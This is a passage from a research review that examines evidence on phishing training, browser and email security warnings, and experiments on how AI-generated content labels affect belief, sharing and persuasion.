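Several older studies lacked a true control group, including two workplace studies that Ho and colleagues describe, in which failure rates fell over time. Many other positive results come from laboratories, where volunteers have agreed to spend time on the material. In one experiment they trained for 15 minutes, far longer than almost any hospital employee spent on a lesson. Good training may therefore be able to teach people something, even though training as usually delivered at work rarely does. Hydari and colleagues cite mindfulness training and game-like rewards for reporting among the methods that can improve behaviour, but warn that the effects may fade or fail to carry over to new lures.

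Figures from the training industry are harder still to interpret. Tóth and colleagues compare their result with a benchmark of 4.1 percent from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training. The benchmark covers firms with ongoing programmes, so it does not show how untrained staff would have responded to the same emails. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) cites the annual breach report of the telecoms company Verizon, which gives a median click rate of 1.4 percent for simulated emails and 2 percent for simulated calls and text messages. At the hospital, the click rate was 1.8 percent for one lure and 30.8 percent for another. Rozema and Davis note that a company can get a rate of about 2 percent by sending emails that are easy to recognise as phishing.

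Large reductions appear only in studies without an untrained comparison group, except for the 2024 trial of reminders, where the counts were very small.

| Study | Untrained employees for comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3,950 | 1.7 points fewer failures with training |
| Lain and colleagues, 2022 | About 7,400 | 27 percent more dangerous actions with training |
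| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | 510 | Fewer repeated failures, with the threat doing as well as the lesson |
| Rozema and Davis | 462 | No significant difference |
| Hydari and colleagues | None | A click raised the risk of another by 1.4 to 7.1 points |
| Tóth and colleagues | None | Failure rate fell from 8.5 to 4.2 percent |

### What two percentage points mean to an attacker

If 1,000 employees receive a phishing email about as tempting as the one on vacation policy, and training reduces the failure rate from 30 to 28 percent, then 280 people click instead of 300. If each click does a similar amount of damage, training prevents almost 7 percent of the damage. But it doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one click to get into the company's systems.

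If each recipient decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the failure rate and n is the number of recipients. For 1,000 recipients, the chance is practically 100 percent whether or not they are trained. For ten, it is 97 percent without training and 96 percent with it. An attacker who wants a 95 percent chance of at least one click must write to ten trained employees instead of nine untrained ones.

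Training can matter more when the lure is weak and the target group is small. On the account login lure, the hospital's failure rate was 3.4 percent without training and about 1.1 percent with it. In an accounting department of 20 people, that would reduce the chance of at least one click from about 50 percent to about 20 percent. However, the attacker can switch to a more effective lure.

For this reason, Ho and colleagues recommend spending more on technical protection that still works after someone has been fooled. Some password managers will not fill in a password on an imitation website. If a login also requires a physical security key, a stolen password may be useless on its own.

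### Does this apply to phishing written by AI?

None of these trials was designed to test training against AI-written messages. The emails in the university records date from before 2021, and training companies' libraries supplied those used at the hospital and the financial technology firm. Attackers have meanwhile begun to use AI. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) cites an analysis in which AI had written 4.7 percent of 386,000 malicious phishing emails in 2024, a figure now two years out of date.

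*Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a research review, cites a 2024 study in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside an organisation were as effective as those by communications professionals. It is less clear whether AI messages are generally more convincing, and *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) calls the earlier findings mixed. The participants in its own survey knew that the messages were simulated and only said what they would do, so their answers cannot be compared with workplace failure rates.

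The failure rates in the older trials are therefore a poor guide to AI-written attacks. The small effect of training may carry over better, because some of its causes do not depend on who wrote the email. For example, busy employees will not read a training page more carefully because the email that led them to it was written by AI.

Lessons about visible mistakes may become less useful. According to the research review *SoK* (2025), AI-written phishing contains fewer obvious grammar and spelling errors and is harder to tell from routine messages by the usual signs. Rozema and Davis question whether the NIST scale, which relies partly on such signs, can still measure how hard these emails are to detect. They call for research on whether training can prepare people for them at all. Until trials test this, there is no good reason to expect training to work better against AI-written phishing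 than it did against older phishing emails.

### Reporting as a shared defence

Employees may be more useful for reporting phishing emails than for resisting every one. When one person reports an email, the security team can remove the other copies or block the linked website, which protects colleagues who would have been fooled.

In the 2022 trial, Lain and colleagues added a button to the company's email program for reporting suspicious messages. About 10 percent of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if an attack reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. This is a projection because the trial sent its emails at random times, not all at once.

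Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. Of their reports, 68 percent correctly identified a malicious email, or 79 percent if spam also counts. False alarms take little staff time if software checks the reports first. Of 7,191 reports about emails from outside the trial, IT staff had to deal with only 689, or about one and a half a day. In the last five months alone, the reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

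Even when people report phishing quickly, someone may click first. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first click and first report for 17 simulated emails that had received both. The report came first for nine of them, typically by about half an hour. For the other eight, a real attacker could have had a password before anyone reported the email, although an early report would still have shortened the time the attacker had to use it.

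Training probably doesn't deserve much credit for this. Both courses at the financial technology firm taught employees to use the reporting button, but 9.7 percent of trained staff reported the test email, compared with 8.9 percent of untrained staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2024 trial, promising a box of chocolates did not increase reporting either. The security company DomainTools is more positive about training, writing in a commentary on Verizon's 2025 breach report that teaching people to report phishing appears to help.

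Thanking people for correct reports may work better. In the 2022 trial, employees who were thanked later reported more often. However, the comparison favours this group, because only people who had already reported a malicious email could be thanked.

AI may also weaken this defence. Security teams can stop a mass attack after one report because the messages look alike. If each employee receives a different message, the team may not recognise them as one attack. Rozema and Davis consider it unclear how well early reports protect against such targeted attacks. If an attacker uses a cloned voice to call a single accountant, there are no other copies to remove, and the first report may come only after the money has gone.

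## Warnings shown at the moment of danger

Browser and email warnings rely on software to detect particular dangerous pages or messages, whereas phishing courses leave employees to spot dangerous messages themselves. The protection a warning offers therefore depends on how often the software is right.

### How browser interstitials work

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes how Chrome and Firefox handled dangerous pages at the time. Both browsers regularly downloaded a list of suspected phishing and malware sites from Google's Safe Browsing service (malware is software that harms or spies on a computer). When a user tried to open a listed address, the browser checked the list again and, if the address was still on it, showed a full-page warning instead of the page. Users could leave by pressing a button or closing the tab. To continue, they had to click a small link, which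 Chrome hid behind another link labelled "Advanced".

Browsers show a different warning page when a website cannot prove its identity. Before an encrypted connection starts, the site must present a certificate, a digital document that confirms who runs it. If the certificate is invalid, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate. Browsers usually cannot determine which. When they can confirm an attack, they show an error page with no option to continue, so users decide only the uncertain cases.

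### The 2013 measurement

Akhawe and Felt recorded how users responded to more than 25 million browser security warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. These users had agreed to share usage statistics with the browser makers. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users dismissed in order to continue.

| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
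| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These rates were surprising because most participants in earlier laboratory studies had ignored certificate warnings. But in one of those studies, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. At home, most people turned back at five of the six warnings.

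Technical knowledge did not seem to make people more careful. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with experts, dismissed 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users dismissed 8.9 percent. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, so its users had no good reason to feel safer. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more confident, more curious about blocked sites or more likely to find warnings patronising.

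People may also have found warnings less believable on familiar websites. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11.2 and 24.9 percent from week to week, while Firefox's hardly changed. Chrome warned about an entire page if it loaded a single item, such as an advertisement, from an address listed as malicious, whereas Firefox silently blocked the item. Akhawe and Felt believe that Chrome users sometimes dismissed correct warnings because they trusted the site.

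Chrome's certificate warning did worst, and people seem to have stopped paying attention to it. The most common certificate error accounted for 56 percent of these warnings. Users dismissed 81.8 percent of the warnings for that error, compared with 57.4 percent of those for expired certificates, which were less common. They also dismissed warnings for the common error faster. Nearly half of users who continued past a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 percent of the warnings.

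### Better design without better understanding

Google then redesigned the certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes two aims, which were to help people understand the danger and to get those who did not understand it to choose safely anyway. The old text had mentioned a certificate from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". The new heading was "Your connection is not private", and the text below it explained that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. A bright blue button led back to safety, while the link for continuing was plain grey and hidden behind "Advanced". The researchers call this opinionated design, because the layout steers people towards one choice.

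People obeyed Chrome's new warning far more often than the old one. In the controlled experiment, 30.9 percent of people turned back with the old warning and 58.3 percent with the new one, according to a presentation by Felt. After Google released the redesign to all Chrome users, the share rose from 37 to 62 percent. But when the researchers tested the wording in short surveys with 7,537 responses, few people understood the threat. The new text explained the source of the danger slightly better than the warnings in four existing browsers, but it had no other clear advantage over them.

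These click-through rates are more than a decade old, and browser designs have since changed. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen a real warning. People gave many different reasons for obeying or ignoring it, and no single problem, such as habituation, explained most of the failures. In 2024, Google began using different icons, colours and text in Chrome to distinguish suspicious downloads from dangerous ones. It reports that users then bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them more quickly (Google, 2024).

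Chrome's designers also try to limit how often warnings appear. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced a plan to warn all users before their first visit to a public website without encryption, starting in October 2026. Chrome would not repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly. In a trial with a small percentage of users, the typical person saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95 percent saw fewer than three.

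### A banner above a phishing email

Interstitials interrupt people, but a simple banner can work too. In the 2022 trial whose training page backfired, Lain and colleagues also tested warnings in the company's email program. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 4,900 and sent them all simulated phishing emails. One group saw no banner, another saw a short banner warning that the email looked suspicious, and the third saw a longer banner that also listed the reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's address and the displayed name.

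| Banner | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 893 |

The short banner reduced dangerous actions by 67 percent and the detailed one by 70 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each group received about 39,300 emails, and the rate of dangerous actions per email fell from 7.6 percent to between 2 and 3 percent. No training programme tested against an untrained control group achieved a reduction nearly as large.

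However, the banners had an advantage they would not have in normal use, because the company put them on every simulated phishing email and on no genuine ones. Employees who had once fallen for a test could therefore learn that a banner meant another test, or at least a malicious email. Lain and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for trials in which banners also appear on legitimate emails that look suspicious. Until such trials are done, the reduction of two thirds is evidence only for banners that are never wrong.

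### Do interstitials against disinformation inform people?

Interstitials can also change which news sources people consult. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) asked 40 students to look up facts with Google. Half saw warning text and an icon beside certain search results, while the other half saw an interstitial after clicking such a result. Each group encountered 40 warnings, two per student. Students clicked the result in 33 of 40 cases when the warning appeared beside it, but continued past the interstitial in only 18 of 40.

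Interviews showed why the small warning failed. Thirteen of the 20 students who received it did not realize they had seen a disinformation warning, including some who had noticed the icon but not the text. Everyone noticed the interstitial, but some did not read it, and seven students took it for a warning about a virus or another security threat and quickly went back.

In a larger experiment, Kaiser and colleagues tested whether understanding the warning mattered. They had 238 online workers find facts in a simulated search engine, with a bonus for correct answers, and compared eight interstitial warnings. Some explained what disinformation is and why it is harmful. The most extreme showed a skull and crossbones with the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous." Across all designs, participants visited another source in 86 percent of the rounds with a warning, compared with 19 percent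 of those without one.

Participants understood some of the designs much better than others, but behaved almost identically whichever one they saw. Among liberals, 87 percent looked elsewhere after the most informative warning and 85 percent after the skull, which hardly anyone had recognised as a warning about disinformation. Warnings that frightened people more were no more effective. There were only 39 observations of the most informative design among liberals, so a difference of ten points could have gone undetected, but there is no sign in these results that explanation caused the large overall effect.

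Kaiser and colleagues suspect that friction was responsible, meaning the extra effort of reading and dismissing a screen when other search results were one click away. They did not test this, as they could have with an interstitial that contained no warning. Some browser evidence counts against the simple idea that more effort leads to fewer dismissals. In 2013, Chrome users dismissed phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though dismissing the warning took two clicks in Chrome and only one in Firefox. Felt and colleagues cite later experiments in which added hurdles increased adherence by between 2 and 15 percent. The effort of clicking may therefore matter less than having an equally good alternative nearby.

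The experiment also measured only which pages people visited, not what they believed. The pages behind the warnings were real news articles that contained the correct answer, so participants were being cautious about accurate information. An interstitial that drives people away from a page protects them if the page is false but harms them if it is true.

### Obeying a warning that is wrong

Newer evidence suggests that explanations do little to help people spot a mistaken warning. Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations*, asked 750 people to play an office worker trying out a new email program. When they clicked a suspicious link, a warning page explained the danger before the site opened. An AI model wrote the explanations for four of the five groups. These explanations either pointed to a clue, such as a misleading link, or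 described what would have made the email safe.

With AI-written explanations that pointed to a clue, participants continued to 11.0 percent of the phishing links and 14.1 percent of the links in a genuine email that the program had flagged by mistake. With the other style of explanation, the figures were 12.0 and 10.0 percent. People turned back about as often when the warning was wrong as when it was right. The comparison involves only one genuine email and participants who had nothing of their own at stake, so it cannot show exactly how much people distinguish correct warnings from mistaken ones.

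Participants found explanations by one AI model, Llama 3.3, easier to understand than those written by people, but they did not click less. Explanations can sometimes help. Cau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding one reduced clicks on warnings that appeared after people had opened the email. But in the studies by Felt, Lain and Kaiser and their colleagues, too, behaviour changed greatly without a matching gain from better information. People seem to treat a warning largely as an instruction, so its benefit depends on whether the software detects danger accurately.

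### Why accurate detectors still raise false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can give mostly false warnings. Suppose a program checks a million emails, of which 1,000 are malicious. If it catches 99 percent of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, it will give 990 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones.

| | Malicious | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
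| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 warnings are correct, or about 9 percent. There are so many more good emails that 1 percent of them far outnumber all the malicious ones. In general, if b is the share of bad items, s the share of bad items the detector catches and f the share of good items it wrongly flags, then:

chance that a warning is correct = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Catching every malicious email would raise the chance that a warning is correct only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the program wrongly flagged one good email in 1,000 instead of one in 100, half of its warnings would be correct. For nine in ten to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one good email in 9,000.

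For the employee who receives 8,800 external emails a year, the original detector would produce about 97 warnings, roughly two a week. Only nine would concern real attacks. An employee who obeyed four in five warnings, whether or not they were correct, would avoid about seven attacks but also ignore about 70 genuine emails, some from customers. An employee who got tired of the false warnings and dismissed every warning would lose the protection.

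This helps to explain the results from 2013. Akhawe and Felt considered false alarms in the Safe Browsing list rare enough to be negligible, and most users obeyed those warnings. Certificate warnings often resulted from badly configured websites, and Chrome users dismissed most of them. But false alarms don't fully explain the results, because the later redesign led many more people to turn back even though detection was no more accurate. Felt and colleagues worried that one kind of warning could make users trust another less, so they kept the red background for malware and phishing warnings and made the background of certificate warnings grey.

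A detector that warns only when it is nearly certain will usually miss more attacks. Chrome checks websites against lists of known phishing sites and also runs a phishing detector inside the browser. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2024) found that this detector caught only 14 percent of phishing websites. If it were the browser's only defence and 82 percent of users turned back, as they did at Chrome's phishing warning in 2013, warnings would stop about 11 percent of visits to phishing sites (0.14 × 0.82 ≈ 0.11). The real figure should be higher because the lists catch more sites, but new phishing pages can do harm before anyone adds them to the lists.

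### Warnings in the middle of a payment

Bank payment screens can use the same kind of interruption, but telephone fraud is harder to detect. The bank can see that an accounting department is sending a large sum to a new recipient, but it usually cannot hear the cloned voice that ordered the transfer. Many honest payments also go to new recipients, so a warning based on these signs alone would often be wrong.

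The criminal may also be on the phone with the victim when a payment warning appears. If the warning includes the question "Has someone told you to keep this payment secret?", the criminal can tell the victim in advance that the bank always asks this and that the correct answer is no. An attacker who is not already in contact with the user cannot prepare them for a browser warning as easily.

Cancelling a payment is also harder than leaving a suspicious website, which usually takes a few seconds. An employee who cancels the transfer may have to defy someone who sounds like the chief executive. Click-through rates for browser warnings therefore poorly predict how well payment warnings work. A better payment screen would let the employee stay safe without appearing to disobey, for example by holding the money for an hour while they call the chief executive on a number from the company directory.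 If the customer continues despite the warning, the law decides who bears the loss.

### Which of these strengths an AI label has

Successful warnings tend to concern a specific threat, interrupt the person, offer an easy way to avoid the threat, and rarely raise a false alarm. Few of the warnings in these studies did all four.

| Warning | Interrupts | Easy safe choice | Few false alarms | Result |
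|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser phishing warning, 2013 | Yes | Leave the page | Yes | 82 to 91 percent turned back |
| Chrome certificate warning, 2013 | Yes | Leave the page | No | 30 percent turned back |
| Email banner in the 2022 trial | No | Ignore the email | Yes, none in the trial | Two thirds fewer dangerous actions |
| Disinformation interstitial | Yes | Use another search result | No, but participants could not tell | 86 percent looked elsewhere |

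The email banner shows that a warning can work without interrupting anyone, at least if it is always right, but the certificate warning shows that interruption alone is not enough. All four warnings concerned the item in front of the person, who could avoid the danger by leaving something alone. These comparisons are rough because the studies differed in much more than warning design.

An AI label also concerns a specific item, but it identifies the item's origin rather than a threat. Most labels, like the small search warning that 13 of 20 students failed to recognise, do not interrupt the viewer. Even viewers who notice a label may not take it as seriously as a security warning. In Kaiser and colleagues' interviews, seven of the 40 students did not consider disinformation a serious threat or thought it less harmful than malware. One student turned back at the interstitial, then tried to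 reach the page after realising that the warning was not about malware.

It is also unclear what a viewer should do after seeing an AI label. People can escape a phishing page by closing it, but someone who watches a labelled political video would have to take in the message while resisting its influence. Viewers could easily skip all AI-made content, but they would miss a lot of harmless and accurate material.

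A label can correctly identify a video as AI-made and still be a false alarm about deception. Suppose one in 100 AI-made videos on a platform is deceptive, and the platform labels every AI-made video and no others. Viewers who treated the label as a warning of deception would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Turning the label into an interstitial, a screen viewers must dismiss before the video plays, would make it hard to overlook, but viewers would dismiss 99 screens before harmless videos for every one before a deceptive video.

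## Experiments with AI labels on text, headlines and images

An AI label shows where an item came from, not whether it is true, but in experiments many people read it as a mild warning. They tend to believe labelled headlines and images a little less, even true ones, but labelled arguments persuade them about as well as unlabelled ones.

### Policy arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a survey experiment that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had summarised the year before. The 1,601 American participants rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. The researchers chose policies that few people had firm views on, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote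 the messages in June 2024, according to the study's 2025 preprint, and the researchers corrected factual errors.

Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, but the stated author differed. One group was told that "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" had generated it, and another was told that a human policy expert had written it. A third group was told nothing about the author.

The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, but the labels made little difference to how far they were persuaded. With the AI label, support rose 1.04 points less than with the human label and 0.11 points more than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

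The experiment could have missed a small effect. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.73 points less persuasion with the AI label than without one to 1.96 points more. At the low end of that range, the label would have removed at most about 18 percent of the message's influence (1.73 / 9.74 ≈ 0.18). Gallegos and colleagues point out that even small effects can matter across a whole electorate. Older participants, however, responded about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

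In the group without a label, 31 percent already thought an AI had written the message, so they would have learned nothing new from one. This weakens the comparison, but some readers would also guess correctly without help under a labelling law. The word "expert" in the label is a bigger problem. Few real labels describe the AI as an expert, and a plainer label might have had a larger effect.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a plainer label. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The article was laid out like a BBC News page. They drew participants from a random sample of addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels used in most label experiments. For half of the participants, the article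 ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 percent of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, but support for the policy hardly changed (a difference of 0.02 points). Readers saw the label only after the article, which may have been too late to affect their opinion. Timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues named the author when they presented the message and also found no effect on support.

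The label had a smaller effect on the half of the British participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. By a rough calculation from the published results, it lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.08 points among these participants and by 0.24 points among the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, the label's effect should shrink as people get used to AI-written text.

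### Headlines

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) is an early and influential study of headlines. In its first experiment, in 2023, nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. For each story, participants saw either a human-written headline or one written by ChatGPT. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were and others rated how likely they were to share them, both on a scale from 1 to 6.

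The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points. Willingness to share them fell by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. Perceived accuracy fell about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and human-written headlines labelled as AI-generated by mistake also lost credibility. The label therefore made participants doubt any headline that carried it, without helping them spot false ones. If one in ten labelled headlines is false, about nine tenths of the total drop in perceived accuracy falls on true headlines.

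Another group saw false headlines labelled "false", as a fact-checker might do. The "false" label reduced ratings of accuracy and sharing by 9.33 percent of the scale, compared with 2.66 percent for the AI label. The difference makes sense, because readers who see an AI label still have to guess whether to believe the headline. Altay and Gilardi conclude that platforms should label false AI-made content as false. But someone first has to establish that it is false, whereas software can apply an AI label as soon as it finds a provenance signal.

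To find out what readers were guessing, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some participants received a definition of "AI-generated" before they saw the labelled headlines.

| What participants read about the label | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|
| No definition | Lower by 0.10 points |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI polished the style | No significant change |
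| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No significant change |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Lower by 0.08 points |

Without a definition, participants reacted much as they did when they knew that AI had done everything. They apparently assumed that no journalist had been involved, which is often untrue of established news organisations. A short label can therefore mislead readers even if it is accurate. More information may help. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which the loss of trust in AI-labelled articles largely disappeared when readers also saw a list of the sources used.

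### Misleading images

The wording of a label on an image affects what people do as well as what they believe. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process labels, which describe how an image was made (for example, "AI-generated"), from harm labels, which warn that the image could mislead people.

In two experiments in late 2023, a total of 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Participants first reported whether they would share, like or comment on the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its main claim.

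Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead had the largest effect, at 0.34 standard deviations. This combined effect was no larger than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

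The "AI-generated" label alone, however, had no significant effect on willingness to share, like or comment in either experiment. In the first experiment, the labels "false", "manipulated" and "artificial" all reduced sharing and liking. A platform could use a process label to show where an image came from, but to slow the spread of a fake it also needs to say that the image is misleading. People share posts for many reasons besides believing them, such as finding them funny.

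Fact-checkers' labels have been studied for longer than AI labels. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which labels on false content generally reduced both belief and sharing, even among people inclined to dismiss such labels as biased. In their experiment, the "false" label lowered belief only slightly more than the AI label, and the difference was not significant. In Altay and Gilardi's study of headlines, the "false" label was more than three times as effective as the AI label. The studies differ in many ways, but the smaller gap for images is plausible, because learning that AI made a picture is a good reason to doubt that it records a real event.

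These effects may be smaller on a real feed. Some participants said they had not noticed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post. Because every image was misleading, the experiments could not show how people would respond to labels on harmless images.

### What labels do to true and unlabelled posts

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-made image. One group saw no labels. A second group saw labels on all the AI-made images and no others. For the third group, one in three posts was mislabelled, so some AI-made images had no label and some human-made images had an AI label.

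| Post | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | People believed it less |
| True claim, AI-made image | People believed it less |
| False claim, human-made image | People believed it more |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

Labels slightly helped participants reject false claims with AI-made images, which they did 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not. Labels also made people doubt true claims and accept false ones illustrated with ordinary photographs. Old photographs with new captions are a common form of misinformation that AI labels cannot expose.

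To weigh the gains against the losses, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated how well participants could tell true claims from false ones. They used a measure called sensitivity, z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0.

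Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. By a rough calculation, this is equivalent to accepting 41 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones without labels, and 40 and 25 percent with them. The difference is tiny and barely significant, but it does not support the hope that labels make people think harder about the truth. Participants seem to have used the labels as a shortcut, even in the group where a third of the posts were mislabelled.

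The extra belief in false claims shown with unlabelled photographs looks like the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues had measured for fact-checkers' warnings. However, Altay and Gilardi looked for this effect in both of their experiments and found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that images and text may work differently. Their instruction to identify false claims may also have contributed, because it encourages participants to look for any available clue. Many AI-made posts on platforms carry no label, so even a weak implied truth effect would help people who avoid labelling.

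*Visible sources and invisible risks*, by Lin and Zhang, reports a more troubling result from China. In spring 2024, 433 people each rated eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Half of the posts were correct and half repeated known rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red label above them that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

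The label made correct posts less credible, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, but made false posts more credible. The size of the second effect is less clear from the published model. If the model's coefficient of −0.922 is the difference between the two effects, false posts gained about 0.7 points. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see machines as objective, which would make false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as poor at explaining, which would make correct posts less believable.

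A simpler explanation may be that the labels made readers less sure of their judgement. The researchers had selected correct posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so uncertainty would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle, lowering the first and raising the second. The experiment also used only eight posts, and Altay and Gilardi found lower ratings for true and false headlines alike, so the rise for false posts needs replication before anyone treats it as a general effect of AI labels. The drop for correct information is better supported because it also appeared in the headline and image experiments.

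### Why a labelled argument keeps its force

At first sight, these results conflict.

| Study | Labelled material | Belief or judged accuracy | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | No significant change | Same persuasion and sharing |
| Wang and colleagues | News article on a policy | Lower | Less interest, same policy support |
| Altay and Gilardi | True and false headlines | Lower for both | Sharing not significantly lower |
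| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading images | Lower | Same sharing with a plain AI label |

Much of the difference comes from whether the text gives reasons for its claim. A headline gives none, so its source is one of the few clues to whether it is true. If a message argues that colleges should pay athletes because their games earn the college money, the reader can consider that reason no matter who wrote it. Knowing the author still helps the reader judge whether the facts are right, but it matters less than it does for a claim made without reasons.

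The origin of a picture matters even more, because a picture serves as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an explosion happened near the Pentagon, and that a convincing photograph of one is nine times as likely to appear if it happened as if it did not. Seeing such a photograph should raise the viewer's odds from 1:9 to 9:9, or a 50 percent chance. If the viewer then learns that AI made the picture, and anyone could have made it whether or not there was an explosion, the picture is no longer evidence and the chance should return to 10 percent. Learning that AI wrote the message on college athletes would not weaken the reasons it gives.

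AI labels on misleading images had a small measured effect, though by this logic it should have been large. Some participants overlooked the label, and others may have already doubted the picture or believed the caption without needing the picture.

Labels can also make arguments less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Gallegos and colleagues likewise suspect that their messages stayed persuasive despite the label because they relied on facts and logic, and expect that a label might weaken personal or emotional appeals more. Their finding would then apply only to persuasion through facts and logic, though that is the style in which AI has been most persuasive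 so far.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the loss of credibility that Wang and colleagues measured made a message one tenth less persuasive. For messages like those of Gallegos and colleagues, that would reduce a 9.74-point effect by about one point. They designed their experiment to detect a three-point difference, so they would probably have missed it. A label can therefore reduce trust in the text and also have an effect on opinion that is too small for these studies to detect.

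Labels can also change what people think of an author without changing what they think of the work. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read one of two very short stories, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or with neither label. Participants thought the story had taken far longer to write when it had the human label, but the label did not reliably change how creative or enjoyable they found it. Similarly, the warnings tested by Ibrahim and colleagues lowered trust in a flattering chatbot without weakening its influence.

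A label's effect may also depend on context. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, where attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only if participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This might help explain why labels had a larger effect on Altay and Gilardi's mixed headlines than on the single message in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment. It is not a full explanation, because Wang and colleagues also showed only one article and still found a loss of perceived accuracy.

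### What people want from labels and how they misread them

Labels are popular. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7 percent of participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5 percent did not. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, a large majority of participants favoured labelling AI-made content, and about 62 percent of all participants expected to find labelled headlines less true. Many people therefore want labels even though they expect them to make headlines less credible.

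Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held group discussions with 18 people. Many saw labels as a way to avoid being deceived and to protect relatives who know less about technology. Most wanted a label on every AI-made image, because they could not agree on which ones were harmless. They found it harder to decide about edited photographs. Some wanted a label for any use of AI, while a few thought a label unnecessary for a filter or a tidied background.

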